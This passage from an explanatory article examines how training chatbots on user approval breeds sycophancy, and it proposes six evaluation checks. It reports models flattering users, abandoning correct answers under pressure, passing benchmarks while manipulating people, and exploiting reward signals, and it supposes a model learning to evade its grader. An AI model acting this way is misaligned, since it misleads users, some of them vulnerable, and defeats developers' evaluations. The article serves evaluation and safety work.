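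The simulated users were also more sycophantic, averaging 3.4 on a ten-point scale against 1.2 for real people. In real conversations, a flattering user tended to make the model more flattering in its next message, and vice versa. With simulated users, the model became less flattering after a flattering message. Testing with simulated users could therefore miss a spiral of flattery between a chatbot and a real person. These results may not apply fully to the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which used other models as users and conversations of only one or two turns.

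There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with real users, which would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a related test in which the model updates continuously on feedback from much milder simulated users. These users praise features such as clarity, accept refusals without objection and never ask for anything harmful. The paper's broader conclusion is that repeated training on a model's own outputs can cause misalignment even when the training looks benign.

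The best evidence from real people, in Kirk and colleagues' study, is less dramatic. Two of the study's models had been trained on preferences that the participants and others had given two years earlier, and these models scored half a point higher for sycophancy on the ten-point scale than the other two. After accounting for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. Each extra point for specific, concrete content went with a rating about 5 points higher, so people rewarded useful detail more than flattery. The training preferences were comparisons between responses, which suggests that replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons doesn't remove the problem.

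### When users thank a model for failing

A model can also get worse because it learns from polite users. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) covers 127 runs of up to a year, in which small Qwen3 models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In most runs, the model shopped in a simulated online store, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. The models started with scores of about 13 to 15 out of 100.

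| How the system chose attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 64 | 61 after a year |
| The model's own judgement, including what the user said | 15, after a peak of 52 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | Runs ended |
| An improved reader that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 on day 60 in the four, 0 in the other |

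Three runs in the third row collapsed after the first night because the reader had scored polite goodbyes as successes. One user asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this conversation the top score, so the model was trained on it even though it had failed to buy anything.

When Kongsilp compared the two readers on recorded reactions, the improved one misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. But it accepted only about two attempts a day, and the four surviving runs slowly lost their gains even though at least 90% of those attempts had succeeded. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but limiting the true-outcome version to two lessons a day would show whether having so few lessons was the cause.

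Across 97 of the two-week runs, runs that learned from a larger share of failures tended to end with lower scores (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher.

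In a second setting, the model handled customer service for customers who couldn't see the company's database. The improved reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successful examples came from one kind of task. Each method had only three runs, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The high share of failures among the accepted conversations is the stronger finding. These customers thanked the model for failures, as the parent did for the wrong dose of syrup.

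The models were tiny, the users were simulated, and the shopping models mostly learned just to complete a purchase. A large chatbot trained on millions of ratings is unlikely to collapse after one bad example. Still, Kongsilp's advice to learn from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and to ignore unclear reactions, should apply more widely.

### Check 1: keep one signal out of training

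The April A/B test failed because it measured the same thing that training had increased. A developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of all reward model training. Meta's version 12 scored very well with the reward model while users engaged less, which shows why developers shouldn't use a training score to judge whether training worked.

The signal reserved for checking the model needs different weaknesses from the one used in training. If OpenAI had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and reserved daily return rates for the check, the April model would still have passed. A pharmacist's review of a sample of the model's answers about medicines would be a better choice, because a pharmacist would mark a wrong dose as wrong even if the answer flattered the user.

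The developer should also check the reserved signal rarely. If a team tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best reserved score, it also selects for versions that benefit from that score's flaws. One solution is to choose the candidate by other measures and use the reserved signal only to decide whether to release it.

### Check 2: score a fixed set that experts have labelled

Users approve of errors they can't see, as Kongsilp's customers did, so experts need to decide what counts as a good answer. Their test set should include questions on which users and experts have disagreed before. It should stay out of the training data and remain the same across releases, so that changes too small to notice between one release and the next are visible over several.

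Suppose the set has 400 questions and the current model answers 360 correctly. The new model corrects 5 of the current model's mistakes but misses 25 questions that the current model got right, so it scores 85% rather than 90%. Because both models answered the same questions, the developer can read the 25 new errors and see whether they have something in common, such as agreeing with a dose the user suggested.

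A developer can also use the same set to test a reward model before using it for training. If the reward model scores the confident 12 ml answer above the correct 6 ml one, the developer has found the problem without having to train a chatbot first.

### Check 3: test for sycophancy

OpenAI's offline tests looked good in April because none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A simple test is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer. If the model answers 180 of 200 neutral questions correctly but abandons 54 of those answers when the user states a wrong one, it gives in 30% of the time.

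The test also needs cases where the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everybody would get a perfect score. And it needs cases without a factual answer, such as a user who wants praise for an impulsive plan to quit their job, because much of the April model's sycophancy occurred in such cases.

The manipulative models in the laboratory test often passed public benchmarks, so these benchmarks aren't enough. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, where the model learned the behaviour, but usually only the developer can do this.

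For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, random samples of real responses contained 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users. The April A/B test lacked this kind of measure. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the reward also produced these results. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader detects, and a separate check by people would be more convincing.

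### Check 4: break results down by use and vulnerability

The model that harmed 2% of users would pass almost any test based on averages, so developers should report results separately for uses such as coding, medical questions and relationship advice. High user ratings can't replace this breakdown, because Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions.

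Some vulnerable groups are so small that a random sample will include few of their members. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 7 people from the first group and 15 from the second. With 800 million weekly users, the first group would be about 560,000 people.

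A developer can test for such harm without diagnosing real users. Williams and colleagues gave a model conversations that differed only in how the user's character was described, which made the change in its advice easy to see. A company could do the same with invented users who are 14, lonely or convinced that their neighbours are spying on them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18.

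### Check 5: measure delayed outcomes

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps with users who change their minds, such as the parent who discovers the wrong dose in the evening, but not with users who stay pleased. Daily return rates had risen for the April model, and in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, but it makes return rates a poor substitute for asking users how they are.

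A delayed check should therefore look at the result of the advice, such as whether the refund arrived, whether the code kept working, and whether the user still endorses the decision a month later. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers one way to do this. It measured changes in what people believed and did after talking to an AI, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Some of the decisions had real stakes.

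Such studies are slow, so a company can't run one for every update. It could run them on a sample of releases and learn which quicker tests predict the outcomes.

### Check 6: limit the weight of the feedback reward

OpenAI believes that the April changes weakened its main reward. Suppose that reward has a weight of 1, and three teams each add another signal with a weight of 0.2. Each addition looks small, but the main reward's share of the total weight falls to 1/1.6, or 62.5%. A limit should therefore cover the combined weight of all signals that depend on users' approval. The developer should also test the combined model as well as each change.

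The weights determine how much quality a model can give up for approval. If the total reward is $w_q q + w_a a$, where $q$ is quality and $a$ is approval, a response that gains $\Delta a$ in approval still scores higher overall as long as it loses less quality than

$$\frac{w_a}{w_q}\,\Delta a.$$

With a weight of 0.9 on quality and 0.1 on approval, one extra point of approval offsets a loss of about 0.11 points of quality. With equal weights, it offsets a loss of a whole point. The two scores must be on comparable scales, because multiplying all the approval scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying their weight by ten.

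The formula doesn't give the right limit for the feedback reward's weight. A developer can find one by training versions of the model with several weights, including zero, and keeping the largest weight at which none of the first five checks gets worse. Comparing the other versions with the zero-weight version also shows what the feedback reward contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison.

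Even a small weight can cause trouble. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" too often with a weight of only 0.1 on predicted hearts. A limit on the weight also does little where the developer's measurements show no conflict between quality and approval. If the quality score misses the harm done to 2% of users, a model that exploits them doesn't lower its score, whatever the weights. The limit therefore comes last and depends on the other checks.

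### What OpenAI has changed

After the April update, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, consider an opt-in trial phase and publish the known limitations of updates. It did not commit to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward, and gave no figure for their weight.

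Later models improved. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. Outside researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, which many users loved. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) reported that one user cried on hearing that it would go.

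OpenAI still has reasons to seek users' approval. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for people on its free and Go plans to reduce excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Arizona's attorney general had sued the company two weeks earlier, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people using it.

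OpenAI considers the thumbs signal "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This is plausible, although crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the BlenderBot messages that users disliked. A developer can use thumbs-downs without turning them into a reward, by having people read the disliked responses and correct the bad ones.
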